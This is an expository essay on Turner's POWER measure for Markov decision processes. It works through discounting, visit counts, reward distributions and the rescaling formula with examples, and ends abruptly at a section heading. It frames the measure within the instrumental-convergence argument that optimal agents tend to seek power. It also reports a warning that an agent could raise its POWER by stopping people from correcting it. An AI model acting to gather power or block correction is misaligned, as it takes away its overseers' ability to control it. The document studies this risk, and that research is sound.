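# POWER, the normalized average optimal value, and how it depends on the discount factor

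## Background: decision processes, discounting and power as the ability to reach many goals

POWER measures how well an agent could do from a given state in a decision problem, on average, if its goal were drawn at random from a chosen distribution of goals. The capitals distinguish it from power in the ordinary sense. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, introduced the measure in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019). He wanted to state precisely, and then test by proof, the worry that capable AI agents with very different goals would all tend to gather resources and resist being switched off. Computing POWER requires a model of the environment, a distribution over goals and a discount factor, which sets how much the future counts. The discount factor is used twice, once in the agent's planning and again when the average is rescaled.

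### A decision process with three states

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that moves among states one step at a time. At each step the agent takes an action, and the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier history.

Suppose a robot can be in a dock, a corridor or a workshop. At the dock it has two actions: stay, or leave for the corridor. From the corridor it can go back to the dock or on into the workshop. The workshop door locks behind it, so every action there leads back to the workshop. A state that no action leaves is called a terminal state, and an action that keeps the agent where it is, such as staying at the dock, is a self-loop. This process is deterministic because each action has one certain outcome. If the floor were slippery and leaving the dock succeeded only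 with probability 0.8, the process would be stochastic.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The robot has two choices at the dock, two in the corridor and effectively one in the workshop, so it has four deterministic policies. Policies may also randomise, but in a finite MDP at least one deterministic policy is optimal.

A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. Suppose the dock has a reward of 0.5, the corridor 0 and the workshop 1. The agent collects the reward of each state it occupies, starting with the current one. Textbook conventions vary, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) attaches rewards to actions and gives terminal states a reward of zero. In Turner's setting, a terminal state can have any reward, and the agent keeps collecting it forever.

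For a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the discounted sum of rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The value of a policy at a state is the expected size of this sum when the agent starts there and follows the policy. Optimal value is the largest value that any policy achieves. From the dock the robot has three distinct futures:

- staying put for ever, worth 0.5/(1−γ);
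- walking to the workshop, worth 0.5 + γ²/(1−γ);
- shuttling between dock and corridor, worth 0.5/(1−γ²).

At γ = 0.9 these come to 5, 8.6 and about 2.6, so the optimal value of the dock is 8.6. At γ = 0.2 staying is worth 0.625 and going to the workshop is worth only 0.55, and the best policy is to stay.

Larger problems have too many policies to list, so the usual method is to work backwards using the Bellman equation. It sets the optimal value of a state equal to the state's own reward plus γ times the expected optimal value of the next state under the best action. At γ = 0.9, the workshop is worth 1/(1−0.9) = 10, the corridor 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the dock 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, as before.

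So the best policy can change with γ even when the goal stays fixed. Naik (2024), in the lecture *Demystifying Discounting*, gives an example of this and a theorem that goes back to David Blackwell in 1962: in any finite MDP, there is a threshold for γ above which the discounted-optimal policies also maximise average reward per step. The threshold is 0.5 for the robot, but it depends on the reward function. If the dock is worth d and the other two rewards are unchanged, leaving is better than staying only when γ exceeds d, so for a dock worth 0.95, γ must be above 0.95. For any γ below 1, taking the nearer reward will still be optimal for some goals, and an average over many goals will include them.

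### The discount factor as a weight and as a chance of continuing

On the first reading, γ is a weight, so a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. In Murphy's example, an agent with γ = 0.99 reaches a reward of 1 after 15 steps, for a discounted reward of 0.86. If it takes 17 steps, the discounted reward is 0.84. The weights also keep the sum of an infinite sequence of rewards finite, provided that the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, connect this reading with impatience in psychology and with interest in economics, where (1−γ)/γ acts as an interest rate. At γ = 0.9, that rate is about 11 per cent a step. The multiplier in the POWER formula is also (1−γ)/γ.

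In the second reading, rewards keep their full size, but after each step the process continues with probability γ and ends with probability 1−γ. Dewanto and Gallagher's examples of such endings are an engine failure, a death, and somebody shutting a robot down. The process is still running at step t with probability γᵗ, so the reward at step t has the same weight in the expected total as in the first reading. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, trace this equivalence to work by Cyrus Derman in 1970. They add that it holds only in expectation. A single run, which might stop at any step, can look quite unlike the smooth discounted sum.

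A small change gives the version that matters most for POWER. Let T be the last step before the process ends. For the process to last until step t and then end, it must continue t times and stop once, so T equals t with probability (1−γ)γᵗ. These probabilities add up to one, and they are the discount weights multiplied by 1−γ. Therefore

(1−γ) × (expected discounted sum of rewards) = expected reward of the state at time T.

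*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general identity, in which the chance of surviving a step also depends on the agent's actions. Setting that extra survival chance to one gives the equation above. For the robot on its way to the workshop at γ = 0.9, the process stops at the dock with probability 0.1, in the corridor with probability 0.09 and in the workshop with probability 0.81. The expected reward at the stopping time is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.86, one tenth of the 8.6 found earlier. This figure is on the same scale as the rewards and cannot exceed the largest of them.

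The expected number of rewards collected before the process ends is 1/(1−γ), which serves as the typical horizon. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* also gives a second measure, ln(½)/ln γ, which is the number of steps needed to cover half of the total discount weight.

| Discount factor | Chance of ending after each step | Typical horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Steps holding half the weight | Weight on a reward ten steps ahead |
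|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 0.90 |

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the horizon tenfold. The horizon in real time also depends on how long each step lasts. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes an industrial process with one-hour steps and a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, which gives a γ of about 0.999998.

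The stopping-time reading of the discount factor assumes that the process has the same chance of ending, 1−γ, in every state and after every action. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that this misdescribes endings that depend on the state or action. If the agent could provoke or prevent a shutdown, the model therefore has to represent that shutdown separately from the discount factor, usually as a terminal state.

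### Visit counts

We can group the discounted sum by state instead of by time step. A policy's discounted visit count for a state is the sum, over all steps t, of γᵗ times the probability of being in that state at step t. If the robot walks from the dock through the corridor to the workshop and stays there, the counts are 1 for the dock, γ for the corridor and γ² + γ³ + … = γ²/(1−γ) for the workshop. At γ = 0.9, these are 1, 0.9 and 8.1.

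These counts add up to 10, which is 1/(1−γ), and the total is the same for every policy and starting state. The agent is always in exactly one state, so the state probabilities at step t sum to one, and that step adds γᵗ to the total. Summing over the steps gives 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). In matrix form, if P holds the one-step transition probabilities under the policy, the counts are the rows of I + γP + γ²P² + …, which equals the inverse of I − γP. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026) derives the total from the fact that each row of P sums to one. A policy therefore determines how this fixed total of discounted time is divided among the states.

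Multiplying the counts by 1−γ gives the probabilities of stopping in each state, which are again 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81. Authors use both versions, sometimes carelessly. Ribera Borrell and colleagues point out that a common formula for expected return treats the raw counts as probabilities, and so is missing a factor of 1/(1−γ). Checking which version a formula uses helps avoid the same error when borrowing it for a POWER calculation.

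The value of a policy is each state's count times its reward, summed over the states: 1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 + 8.1 × 1 = 8.6. The counts depend on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards, so we can compute them once and reuse them for every goal. The optimal value for a goal is then the largest total that any available set of counts gives. Turner built the theory of POWER on this fact. At the dock, the robot can choose among three sets of counts, one for each of the futures listed above, and each is best for some goal. Even shuttling is best if the corridor is worth 1 and the other two states are worth 0, because it then earns γ/(1−γ²), while walking to the workshop earns γ and staying put earns 0. In the workshop, the robot has only one set available, so it has no choice to make, whatever the goal.

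### Power as an ability

That difference between the dock and the workshop is close to what many people mean by power. Turner started from an informal definition of power as the ability to achieve goals in general. Money gives power because it helps with many aims. Physical restraint takes power away, and a deactivated agent has none. Philosophers call this the dispositional view of power, and the later version of Turner's paper refers to Faridun Sattarov's account of it. A disposition is a property that a thing has whether or not it ever shows, as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. On this view, an agent has power if it could achieve a range of goals, even if it pursues only one of them or does nothing.

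An agent can have power in this sense without having power over anyone. The robot has it alone in its three rooms, and Turner left settings with several agents to later work. Power also need not help an agent achieve its actual goal. For example, with a reward of 1 in the workshop and γ = 0.9, the robot does best by entering a room where it will never have a choice again.

AI safety researchers wanted a formal definition of power because they were already relying on an informal one. The instrumental convergence thesis, which Steve Omohundro put forward in 2008 and Nick Bostrom developed in 2014, is that agents with widely different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Turner gives the example of a traveller who must reach a random point on Earth as fast as possible, and who will probably start by driving to the nearest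 airport. Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the planet into computing equipment. Sceptics replied that the thesis attributes a human trait to machines. Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that "thinking does not imply subjugating", and others suggested that cooperation might be as useful as domination for most goals. Both sides had plausible examples, so examples could not settle the dispute. With a definition of power inside an MDP, researchers can ask whether the best policies for most goals lead to states with more power, without making assumptions about psychology. Turner's 2019 claim that the theorems contradicted the sceptics was too strong, because the theorems are about optimal policies in small, fully specified worlds. Learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, a limitation acknowledged in the later version of the paper.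 The theorems do show that a tendency to seek power can come from the structure of an environment, without any human-like urge.

### From the 2019 draft to the 2021 paper

The paper changed a good deal before publication. The 2019 and 2020 drafts had "farsighted" agents in the title, meaning agents with a discount factor close to 1. These drafts covered only deterministic environments, and they drew goals by sampling each state's reward independently from the same distribution (IID reward). In the 2019 draft, that distribution was continuous and lay between 0 and 1.

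The final version, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021. In it, Turner and his co-authors allowed stochastic environments and much more general distributions over reward functions, including distributions that favour particular states. Under an arbitrary distribution, the state with more options is not guaranteed to have more POWER, because the distribution may put all the reward elsewhere. The 2021 theorems therefore cover every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. They show that, under certain symmetries in the environment, at least as many of these reassignments give the state with more options more POWER as give it less.

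The 2019 draft also uses different vocabulary. It calls a vector of discounted visit counts a "possibility", and its "optimality measure" later became optimality probability, the chance that a given action is optimal for a randomly drawn goal. It helps to check which version a claim about POWER credited only to Turner comes from, because a result for IID reward in a deterministic world may not carry over to the general setting.

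## Choosing a reward distribution and averaging optimal value over it

An optimal value belongs to one goal. The 8.6 found for the robot's dock holds for one set of rewards, and another goal would give another figure. To get a single number for the dock, we choose a reward distribution, which is a probability distribution over reward functions, and average the optimal values over it. Turner calls the result the average optimal value. For a state s, a discount factor γ and a reward distribution D,

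V*_D(s, γ) = E[V*_R(s, γ)], where R is a random draw from D.

For each reward function we draw, the agent learns it and follows the best policy for it, and we record the value. We then average these values over the distribution. The agent therefore always knows its reward function when it acts, and only the person measuring is uncertain about which one it has.

### The best of several draws

Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms and must then stay there, and each room's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. Each room's reward averages 1/2 per step, so an agent that chooses before learning the rewards expects 1/2, the maximum of the averages. If it learns the rewards first, it can choose the room with the larger one, which is 2/3 on average.

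With k rooms, the best reward is below v only if all k rewards are, and this has probability vᵏ. The density of the best reward is the derivative, kvᵏ⁻¹, so its mean is

∫₀¹ v · kvᵏ⁻¹ dv = k/(k+1).

That gives 1/2 for one room, 2/3 for two, 3/4 for three and 10/11 for ten. The second room adds 1/6 and the tenth adds only 1/110.

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) calls the gap between the two calculations the value of reward information. He proves that it is never negative, since an agent that learns its goal can still follow whatever policy it would have chosen without knowing it. With IID reward, the gap accounts for every difference in average optimal value between states, because the mean reward is the same everywhere and an agent that knew only the mean would do equally well from any state. For uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, that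 agent would expect a total discounted reward of 0.5/(1−0.9) = 5. Any average optimal value above 5 comes from being able to choose a policy after the goal is known.

### Three states worked by hand

Turner illustrates the definition with three states from a small deterministic environment, using uniform IID rewards. One state is terminal. The other two, on the left and right of his diagram, each have a self-loop and one neighbour. From the left state's neighbour, the agent must return immediately, but it can stay at the right state's neighbour, which has its own self-loop.

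In the terminal state the agent collects one random reward for ever, and the average optimal value is

1/2 × 1/(1−γ).

For the left state, let a be its own reward and b its neighbour's. If the agent stays, it collects a, a, a, a and so on. If it keeps visiting the neighbour, it collects a, b, a, b. Both plans give a at steps 0, 2, 4, …, so only the odd steps differ, and there the agent can have the larger of a and b. The averages run 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 2/3, …, and the discounted sum is

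1/2 + γ/(1−γ²) × (2/3 + γ/2).

From the right state, the agent can move to the neighbour if b is larger and remain there. It then collects the larger reward at every step after the first:

1/2 + γ/(1−γ) × 2/3.

At γ = 0.9 the three values are 5, about 5.79 and 6.5. The left and right states both offer two rewards to choose between, but from the left state the agent can collect the neighbouring state's reward only half the time. Every formula includes 1/2 for the current state, which the agent occupies whatever it does. At γ = 0.99 the values are 50, 58.3 and 66.5, because the discount weights add up to ten times as much. We therefore have to rescale average optimal values before comparing them across discount factors.

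Average optimal value also depends on how soon options become available. In a 2020 draft, Turner compares a state that offers an immediate choice between two terminal states with a state that offers a choice among three after one forced step. The first has an average optimal value of 1/2 + (2/3)γ/(1−γ), and the second has 1/2 + γ/2 + (3/4)γ²/(1−γ). The two values are equal at γ = 2/3. The first state has the higher value below that point (1.17 against 1.13 at γ = 0.5), and the second has the higher value above it (7.03 against 6.5 at γ = 0.9).

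These sums are easy because the goals fall into simple groups, such as those with a above b and those with b above a. In general, we have to divide the reward functions according to which set of visit counts is best, and integrate over each region. The robot's dock already has three regions, whose boundaries move as γ changes.

### Waiting for a task

The same quantity also arises in another setting. In the 2020 draft, an agent periodically receives a task drawn from a known distribution, in an environment where it can get from any state to any other. It has as much free time as it needs between tasks. To do well over the long run, it should use that time to go to the state with the highest average optimal value and wait there. Edouard Harris, who ran experiments on POWER in gridworlds, compares this to how people who don't yet know what they want from life can still save money, make contacts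 and learn useful things.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) turns this into a theorem. In its model, a human knows the true reward function and reveals it to the agent at some random later time. The paper's examples are an Uber driver with no passenger, who heads for a spot near many likely customers, and an empty restaurant preparing for a range of orders. The agent's expected return splits into two parts. Before the reveal, it collects rewards knowing only their average size. From the reveal onwards, it acts optimally, and this part of the return depends on the POWER of the state it is in at that time.

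If every state has the same mean reward, as with IID reward, the agent can't affect the first part. It should then wait where POWER is high, and under IID reward the state with the highest POWER also has the highest average optimal value. If the means differ, the agent has to trade the two parts off against each other. Turner and colleagues show that when the reveal has the same probability p at every step, the best waiting policy is optimal for a new reward function and a discount factor of (1−p)γ. The new function gives each state 1−p times its mean reward plus p times its average optimal value.

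The theorem assumes that the human reveals the goal at a time the agent can't influence. The paper warns that an agent sharing the world with people might raise its own POWER by stopping them from correcting it, in which case maximising POWER while waiting for the goal would be a bad idea.

### How the choice of distribution changes the answer

Average optimal value is defined only for a given reward distribution D, and the choice of D can change the ranking of states as well as their values. The table gives the three states' average optimal values at γ = 0.9 under five distributions, in a world consisting of those states and the two neighbours.

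| Reward distribution | Terminal state | Left state | Right state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform draws from 0 to 1 | 5 | 5.79 | 6.5 |
| Independent uniform draws from −1 to 1 | 0 | 1.58 | 3 |
| A reward of 1 in one of the five states, picked at random, and 0 elsewhere | 2 | 2.95 | 3.8 |
| One uniform draw from 0 to 1, shared by all states | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A reward of 1 in the terminal state and 0 elsewhere, with certainty | 10 | 0 | 0 |

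Changing the range of the rewards doesn't change the order of the states, as long as we make the same change everywhere. Turner shows that if we multiply every reward by a positive number m and then add b, the average optimal value becomes m times the old one plus b/(1−γ). With m = 2, b = −1 and γ = 0.9, for example, a state's average goes from 6.5 to 3, so a reported average is of little use without the range of the rewards.

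Turner defines average optimal value only for reward distributions with bounded support, which means that all rewards lie between two fixed limits. The optimal value for any goal then lies between those limits divided by 1−γ, so the average must exist. Some unbounded distributions, such as the Cauchy, have no mean and would not give a finite average. Normally distributed rewards would, but the definition still excludes them because they are unbounded.

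Independence between states' rewards matters more than it might seem. In the fourth row of the table, each state's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, as in the first row, but the right state loses its whole advantage because the two rewards the agent can choose between are always equal. If the neighbour's reward is instead always 1 minus the right state's own, the larger of the two averages 3/4 and the right state's value rises to 7.25. Real goals probably contain a good deal of both patterns. For example, a goal that rewards a clean kitchen will reward thousands of slightly different clean-kitchen states, and moving among them gains the agent little.

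The value of extra options depends on the shape of the reward distribution. If each option's reward is independently 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, one option is worth 0.01 on average, and ten are worth 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096, nearly ten times as much. With uniform rewards, going from one option to ten less than doubles the expected best reward. If rewards are 1 with probability 0.99, extra options add almost nothing, because the first option's reward is nearly always 1.

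States can also have different reward distributions. In an example from Turner's thesis, an agent chooses among three terminal states, two with uniform rewards and one whose reward is below v with probability v². All three rewards are below v with probability v × v × v² = v⁴, so the expected best reward is 4/5, compared with 3/4 if all three were uniform. The third state's reward has the same distribution as the better of two uniform draws, so adding that state raises the expected best reward as much as adding two uniform states would.

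Rewards in these calculations depend only on the state, as they do in Harris. The distribution therefore can't include a goal such as reaching the workshop by the back door, or never taking the same action twice, unless the modeller adds states that record the relevant history. With IID reward, adding states can also raise the expected best reward. Suppose we split the right state's neighbour into two states, one with the light on and one with it off, both reachable from the right state and each with its own self-loop. The agent now has three independent rewards to choose from instead of two, and the expected best rises from 2/3 to 3/4. If nobody's goals depend on the light, the increase comes only from how we described the room. Anyone comparing two parts of an environment therefore needs to describe both in about the same detail.

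The last row of the table is the extreme case. Turner uses such a distribution to show that even a terminal state can have the most POWER if all the reward is there. The 2020 draft assumed IID reward because a sufficiently tailored distribution could make any part of an environment look attractive.

The distribution must favour particular goals fairly strongly to reverse a clear ranking, though. The average for a mixture of two distributions is the weighted average of the results for each, as Turner proves for POWER. Suppose we give weight 1−w to the uniform distribution and w to the goal that rewards only the terminal state. At γ = 0.9, the right state leads by 1.5 under the first and trails by 10 under the second, so it stays ahead until w reaches 1.5/11.5, or about 13 per cent. The left state leads by only 0.79 under the uniform distribution and falls behind at about 7 per cent. A calculation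 like this is a quick check on any claim that one state has more POWER than another.

### Agents built for a single goal

A commenter on Harris's post asked why we should average over goals at all. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might be very badly suited to anything else, yet most people would call it powerful if it were strongly superhuman.

Harris replied that such a system would probably go through two phases. In the first it gathers resources, perhaps by turning the Earth into computing hardware, which puts it in much the same position as a system that wants thumbtacks or safety pins. That position has high POWER because the paths to so many goals pass through it. In the second phase the system spends what it has gathered, its path diverges from those of systems with other goals, and its POWER falls. Harris expects it to reach zero eventually. With rewards between 0 and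 1, POWER would not fall all the way to zero, since even a terminal state has an average reward of 1/2, but the agent would have no choices left. He offered this as a hypothesis and suggested testing it by plotting the POWER of each state an agent visits on the way to its goal.

This seems right about the agent's path, but it doesn't quite answer the objection, which was about how the agent is built. Average optimal value assumes the best possible policy for every goal in the distribution, including goals the actual agent could never pursue competently. A paperclip machine surrounded by resources would therefore score highly because of what a different agent could do in its place. If the machine's specialised body is part of the state and limits the available actions, the score drops, and POWER then differs from the everyday meaning of "power". Either way, we should measure how well the machine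 can make paperclips by computing the optimal value for that goal alone.

Averaging over D also does not assume that real goals come from D. A uniform distribution over reward functions is a neutral starting point. Turner notes that it has the highest entropy of any distribution on that range, so it builds in the fewest assumptions. But we know something about real goals. The 2021 paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but adds that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. The 2020 draft goes further and conjectures that power-seeking is also optimal for most of the goals people would plausibly write down, though none of the theorems establishes this. Anyone with evidence about the likely goals can build it into D. If a cleaning robot's plausible tasks all require regular charging, a dead end with a charger might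 have a higher average optimal value than the busiest junction in the building, although uniform rewards would rank the junction higher.

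## Rescaling the average so that discount factors can be compared

An average optimal value of 50 is hard to interpret on its own. With rewards between 0 and 1, it could come from an agent that nearly always gets a reward close to 1 at γ = 0.98, or from an agent stuck in a terminal state at γ = 0.99. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) presents the average as only a first pass at defining the power of a state. In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues adjust it to get POWER:

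POWER_D(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)], where R is a random draw from D.

The formula applies when γ is strictly between 0 and 1. It makes three corrections to the average optimal value. We can illustrate them with the right state from the three-state example, which has an average optimal value of 6.5 at γ = 0.9 with uniformly distributed rewards.

### Three corrections

Turner and colleagues object to counting the current state's reward, R(s), because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The right state's own reward averages 0.5, so subtracting it leaves 6.

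Discounted visit counts add up to 1/(1−γ), so values grow without limit as γ approaches 1, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. Multiplying by 1−γ removes this growth. In an example from *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024), an agent circles through three states and earns 3 on one of the three moves, an average of 1 per step. Just before the rewarded move, the value is 6.15 at γ = 0.8, 11.07 at γ = 0.9 and 101.01 at γ = 0.99. Multiplying by 1−γ gives 1.23, 1.11 and 1.01, all close to the average reward. Multiplying a state's visit count by 1−γ gives what *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as the discounted fraction of time spent in that state. At γ = 0.9, the visit count of 6 for the right state becomes 0.6.

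Without the current reward, the sum starts one step ahead, with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on. Multiplying these weights by 1−γ makes them add up to γ instead of 1. Dividing by γ removes this one-step delay, and the right state's 0.6 becomes 2/3.

After rescaling, the rewards one, two and three steps ahead have weights 1−γ, (1−γ)γ and (1−γ)γ². At γ = 0.9 these are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. The weights over all future steps sum to one, so each goal gives a weighted average of the future rewards under the best policy. POWER is the mean of these averages over the reward distribution, and it is in the same units as the rewards. If γ is the probability that the process continues at each step, POWER is the expected reward when the process stops, given that it survives the current step.

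Anyone computing POWER with existing software should check where its discounted sum begins. Naik and colleagues start with the reward for the next move and don't discount it. If that reward belongs to the state the agent arrives in, their convention already leaves out R(s) and the extra factor of γ, so POWER is the average optimal value multiplied by 1−γ. Applying the full formula would correct for both twice and give the right state 0.685 instead of 0.667.

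### POWER as the value of the best next state

We can also write POWER in terms of successor states, the states the agent can be in one step later. The Bellman equation for a single reward function is

V*_R(s, γ) = R(s) + γ × max over actions of E[V*_R(s′, γ)],

where s′ is the successor state and the expectation covers any randomness in the move. If we subtract R(s), divide by γ and multiply by 1−γ, the right-hand side becomes the best expected value of (1−γ)V*_R(s′, γ). Averaging over reward functions gives

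POWER_D(s, γ) = E[max over actions of E[(1−γ)V*_R(s′, γ)]].

The outer expectation is over reward functions and the inner one is over successor states. We can check the algebra with the robot's original goal, which has rewards of 0.5 in the dock, 0 in the corridor and 1 in the workshop. At γ = 0.9, the dock is worth 8.6 and the corridor 9. The corridor is the best successor to the dock, and multiplying its value by 1 − γ gives 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The definition gives the same result, since (0.1/0.9) × (8.6 − 0.5) = 0.9. At γ = 0.2, the robot does better by staying in the dock, so the best successor is the dock itself, and both calculations give 0.5. The dock's POWER at a given γ is the average of this figure over all the goals in the distribution.

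The maximum has to be taken before averaging over goals. In the three-state example, the right state's successors are itself and its neighbour, both with an average optimal value of 6.5 at γ = 0.9. If the agent had to choose between them before learning its goal, it would get 0.1 × 6.5 = 0.65 either way. An agent that knows the goal gets 2/3. Averaging before taking the maximum would therefore understate POWER.

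Turner and colleagues use the same comparison to prove a lower bound:

POWER(s) ≥ (1−γ) × (lowest expected next reward under any action) + γ × (highest expected next POWER under any action).

Suppose the agent must choose its first move before learning the goal, and picks the one that leads to the highest expected POWER. It then receives the next state's reward with weight 1−γ and that state's POWER with weight γ. Learning the goal before the first move can only improve on this, so it gives a lower bound on the current state's POWER. We can calculate this bound from the POWER of the successor states, without solving the problem again for every goal. If γ is close to 1, a state that can reach a high-POWER state in one step with certainty must have nearly as much POWER. For example, a state whose only exit leads to the right state has a POWER of 0.65 at γ = 0.9 and 0.583 at γ = 0.5.

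### The three states after rescaling

With uniform IID rewards, the three states have these values:

- terminal state: 1/2;
- left state: (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ);
- right state: 2/3.

The terminal state's average optimal value rises from 5 at γ = 0.9 to 50 at γ = 0.99, but its POWER is 1/2 at both because any weighted average of a constant reward equals that reward. The right state's POWER also does not depend on γ, since the expected reward is 2/3 at every step after the first.

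The left state's POWER does depend on γ. The odd steps, on which the agent has a choice of reward, have a total weight of 1/(1+γ), and the even steps have a total weight of γ/(1+γ), so POWER is (2/3) × 1/(1+γ) + (1/2) × γ/(1+γ). It falls from 0.611 at γ = 0.5 to 0.588 at γ = 0.9 and 0.584 at γ = 0.99, because raising γ moves weight from the next step, where the agent has a choice, to later steps, half of which give it none. So an agent that cares more about the future can have less POWER in the same state, although its unscaled average is higher.

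### Leaving out a correction

Since the right state's POWER is 2/3 at every discount factor, any variation in its score under a different formula comes from the formula.

| Formula | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, with all three corrections | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Without subtracting R(s) | 50.17 | 1.167 | 0.672 |
| Without multiplying by 1−γ | 0.673 | 1.333 | 66.67 |
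| Without dividing by γ | 0.007 | 0.333 | 0.660 |
| Multiplying by 1−γ only | 0.502 | 0.583 | 0.665 |

If we keep R(s), the formula adds (1−γ)/γ times the state's mean reward to POWER. As γ approaches 0, this term grows without limit unless the mean reward is zero. As γ approaches 1, the term approaches 0, because a single step contributes almost nothing to an average over a long future.

Without the factor 1−γ, we get POWER divided by 1−γ. This makes little difference near γ = 0, but as γ approaches 1 the score grows without limit for any state with non-zero POWER. If we don't divide by γ, we get γ times POWER. This is close to POWER when γ is near 1, but it falls to zero for every state as γ approaches 0, so we could no longer tell a state with a thousand exits from a dead end.

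Multiplying the average optimal value by 1−γ alone is a stronger alternative. The result is a weighted average, with weight 1−γ on the mean reward of the current state and γ on POWER, and it stays finite as γ approaches 0 or 1. When γ is above 0.99 and rewards are between 0 and 1, it differs from POWER by less than 0.01. But as γ approaches 0, it approaches the mean reward of the current state, which doesn't depend on what the agent can do next. POWER also has a well-defined limit at both 0 and 1, even though its formula divides by zero at γ = 0 and optimal values are generally infinite at γ = 1.

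Naik and colleagues deal with exploding values differently, by subtracting the average reward per step from every reward. The values in their three-state loop become 1.15, 1.07 and 1.01. This helps a learning algorithm, which then has to learn only the differences between states. But it would be a poor way to measure power, because the long-run average reward is much of what we want to know. If we subtracted each goal's best long-run average, the terminal state would score 0 and the right state −1/6, at any discount factor. The right state would score lower because its agent sometimes has to leave a poor current state to reach a better one, and the subtraction removes everything it gains afterwards.

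### Units of reward

If we multiply every state's reward by a positive number m and then add b, POWER is also multiplied by m and increased by b. The added b is the same at every discount factor, whereas average optimal value gains b/(1−γ). For example, if uniform rewards range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the terminal state's POWER goes from 1/2 to 0 and the right state's from 2/3 to 1/3, for any γ.

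*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes POWER as a support function averaged over a prior, which makes this rule easy to see. A support function takes a set of vectors and a direction, and returns the largest dot product between the direction and any vector in the set. For POWER, each vector lists the share of future discounted time that one policy spends in each state, and the direction is the list of rewards. Doubling the rewards doubles every dot product, including the largest. Adding b to every reward adds b to every dot product, because the shares add up to one. The rule fails when m is negative, because multiplying the rewards by a negative number turns the best policy into the worst.

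The rule also limits what we can conclude from POWER values. With rewards between 0 and 1, the right state has a third more POWER than the terminal state. If the rewards run from 10 to 11, the two values are 10.67 and 10.5, a difference of less than 2 per cent, although the agent's situation is the same. Saying that one state has "twice as much POWER" as another therefore means little unless the reward scale has a meaningful zero. It is safer to compare differences in POWER, because changing the scale multiplies them all by the same m.

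### When the order of states changes

At a fixed γ, rescaling subtracts each state's mean reward and multiplies the result by a positive number. If two states have the same mean reward, as they always do under IID reward, rescaling preserves their order. At γ = 0.9, the right state's average optimal value is 1.5 higher than the terminal state's, and its POWER is 1.5/9 = 1/6 higher. The order also changes at the same values of γ as before rescaling. In the earlier comparison between two immediate options and three options after a forced step, the POWER values are 2/3 and 1/2 + γ/4, which are still equal at γ = 2/3.

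This holds only when γ is the same for both states. The terminal state's average optimal value is 50 at γ = 0.99, far above the right state's 6.5 at γ = 0.9, but the terminal state's POWER is lower.

If the mean rewards differ, subtracting R(s) can reverse the order even at one discount factor. Imagine a gallery whose reward is always 1 and a landing whose reward is always 0. The gallery has one exit, to a terminal room. The landing has two exits, to two other terminal rooms, and all three rooms have independent uniform rewards. The average optimal values are

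- gallery: 1 + (1/2)γ/(1−γ);
- landing: (2/3)γ/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.5, the average optimal value is 1.5 at the gallery and 0.67 at the landing, and the gallery's stays higher until γ reaches 6/7. But the gallery's POWER is lower at every discount factor, at 1/2 compared with 2/3 for the landing. The gallery's average is higher below 6/7 only because it includes a reward that the agent is already getting and cannot change.

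The subtraction removes only the current reward, though. Suppose one one-way hallway leads to the gallery and another leads to the landing. At γ = 0.5, the hallway to the gallery has a POWER of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the hallway to the landing has 0.33. From the hallway, the gallery's guaranteed reward is one step in the future, so POWER includes it even though the agent has no choice about collecting it. When mean rewards differ between states, a high POWER can therefore reflect high mean rewards on a forced path as well as a range of options. IID reward avoids this problem because every forced step has the same mean reward.

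### The formula in the early drafts

Turner's early drafts subtracted the common mean reward instead of R(s). The two formulas give the same POWER under the IID reward those drafts assumed, because every state's reward averages to the common mean and we can take the average before or after subtracting.

The 2021 paper allows states to have different mean rewards, in which case the common mean in the old formula has no obvious replacement. We might try the average across all states, which is 0.5 for the gallery, the landing and the three terminal rooms. At γ = 0.5 the gallery would then score 1 and the landing 0.17, which is the wrong order again. The gallery's score would also grow without limit as γ approached 0, because subtracting 0.5 from its reward of 1 leaves 0.5 to be divided by γ. The successor-state identity would fail as well, since it holds only if the current state's reward cancels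 exactly. The formula in the early drafts is therefore suitable only where all states have the same mean reward.

### Minimum and maximum

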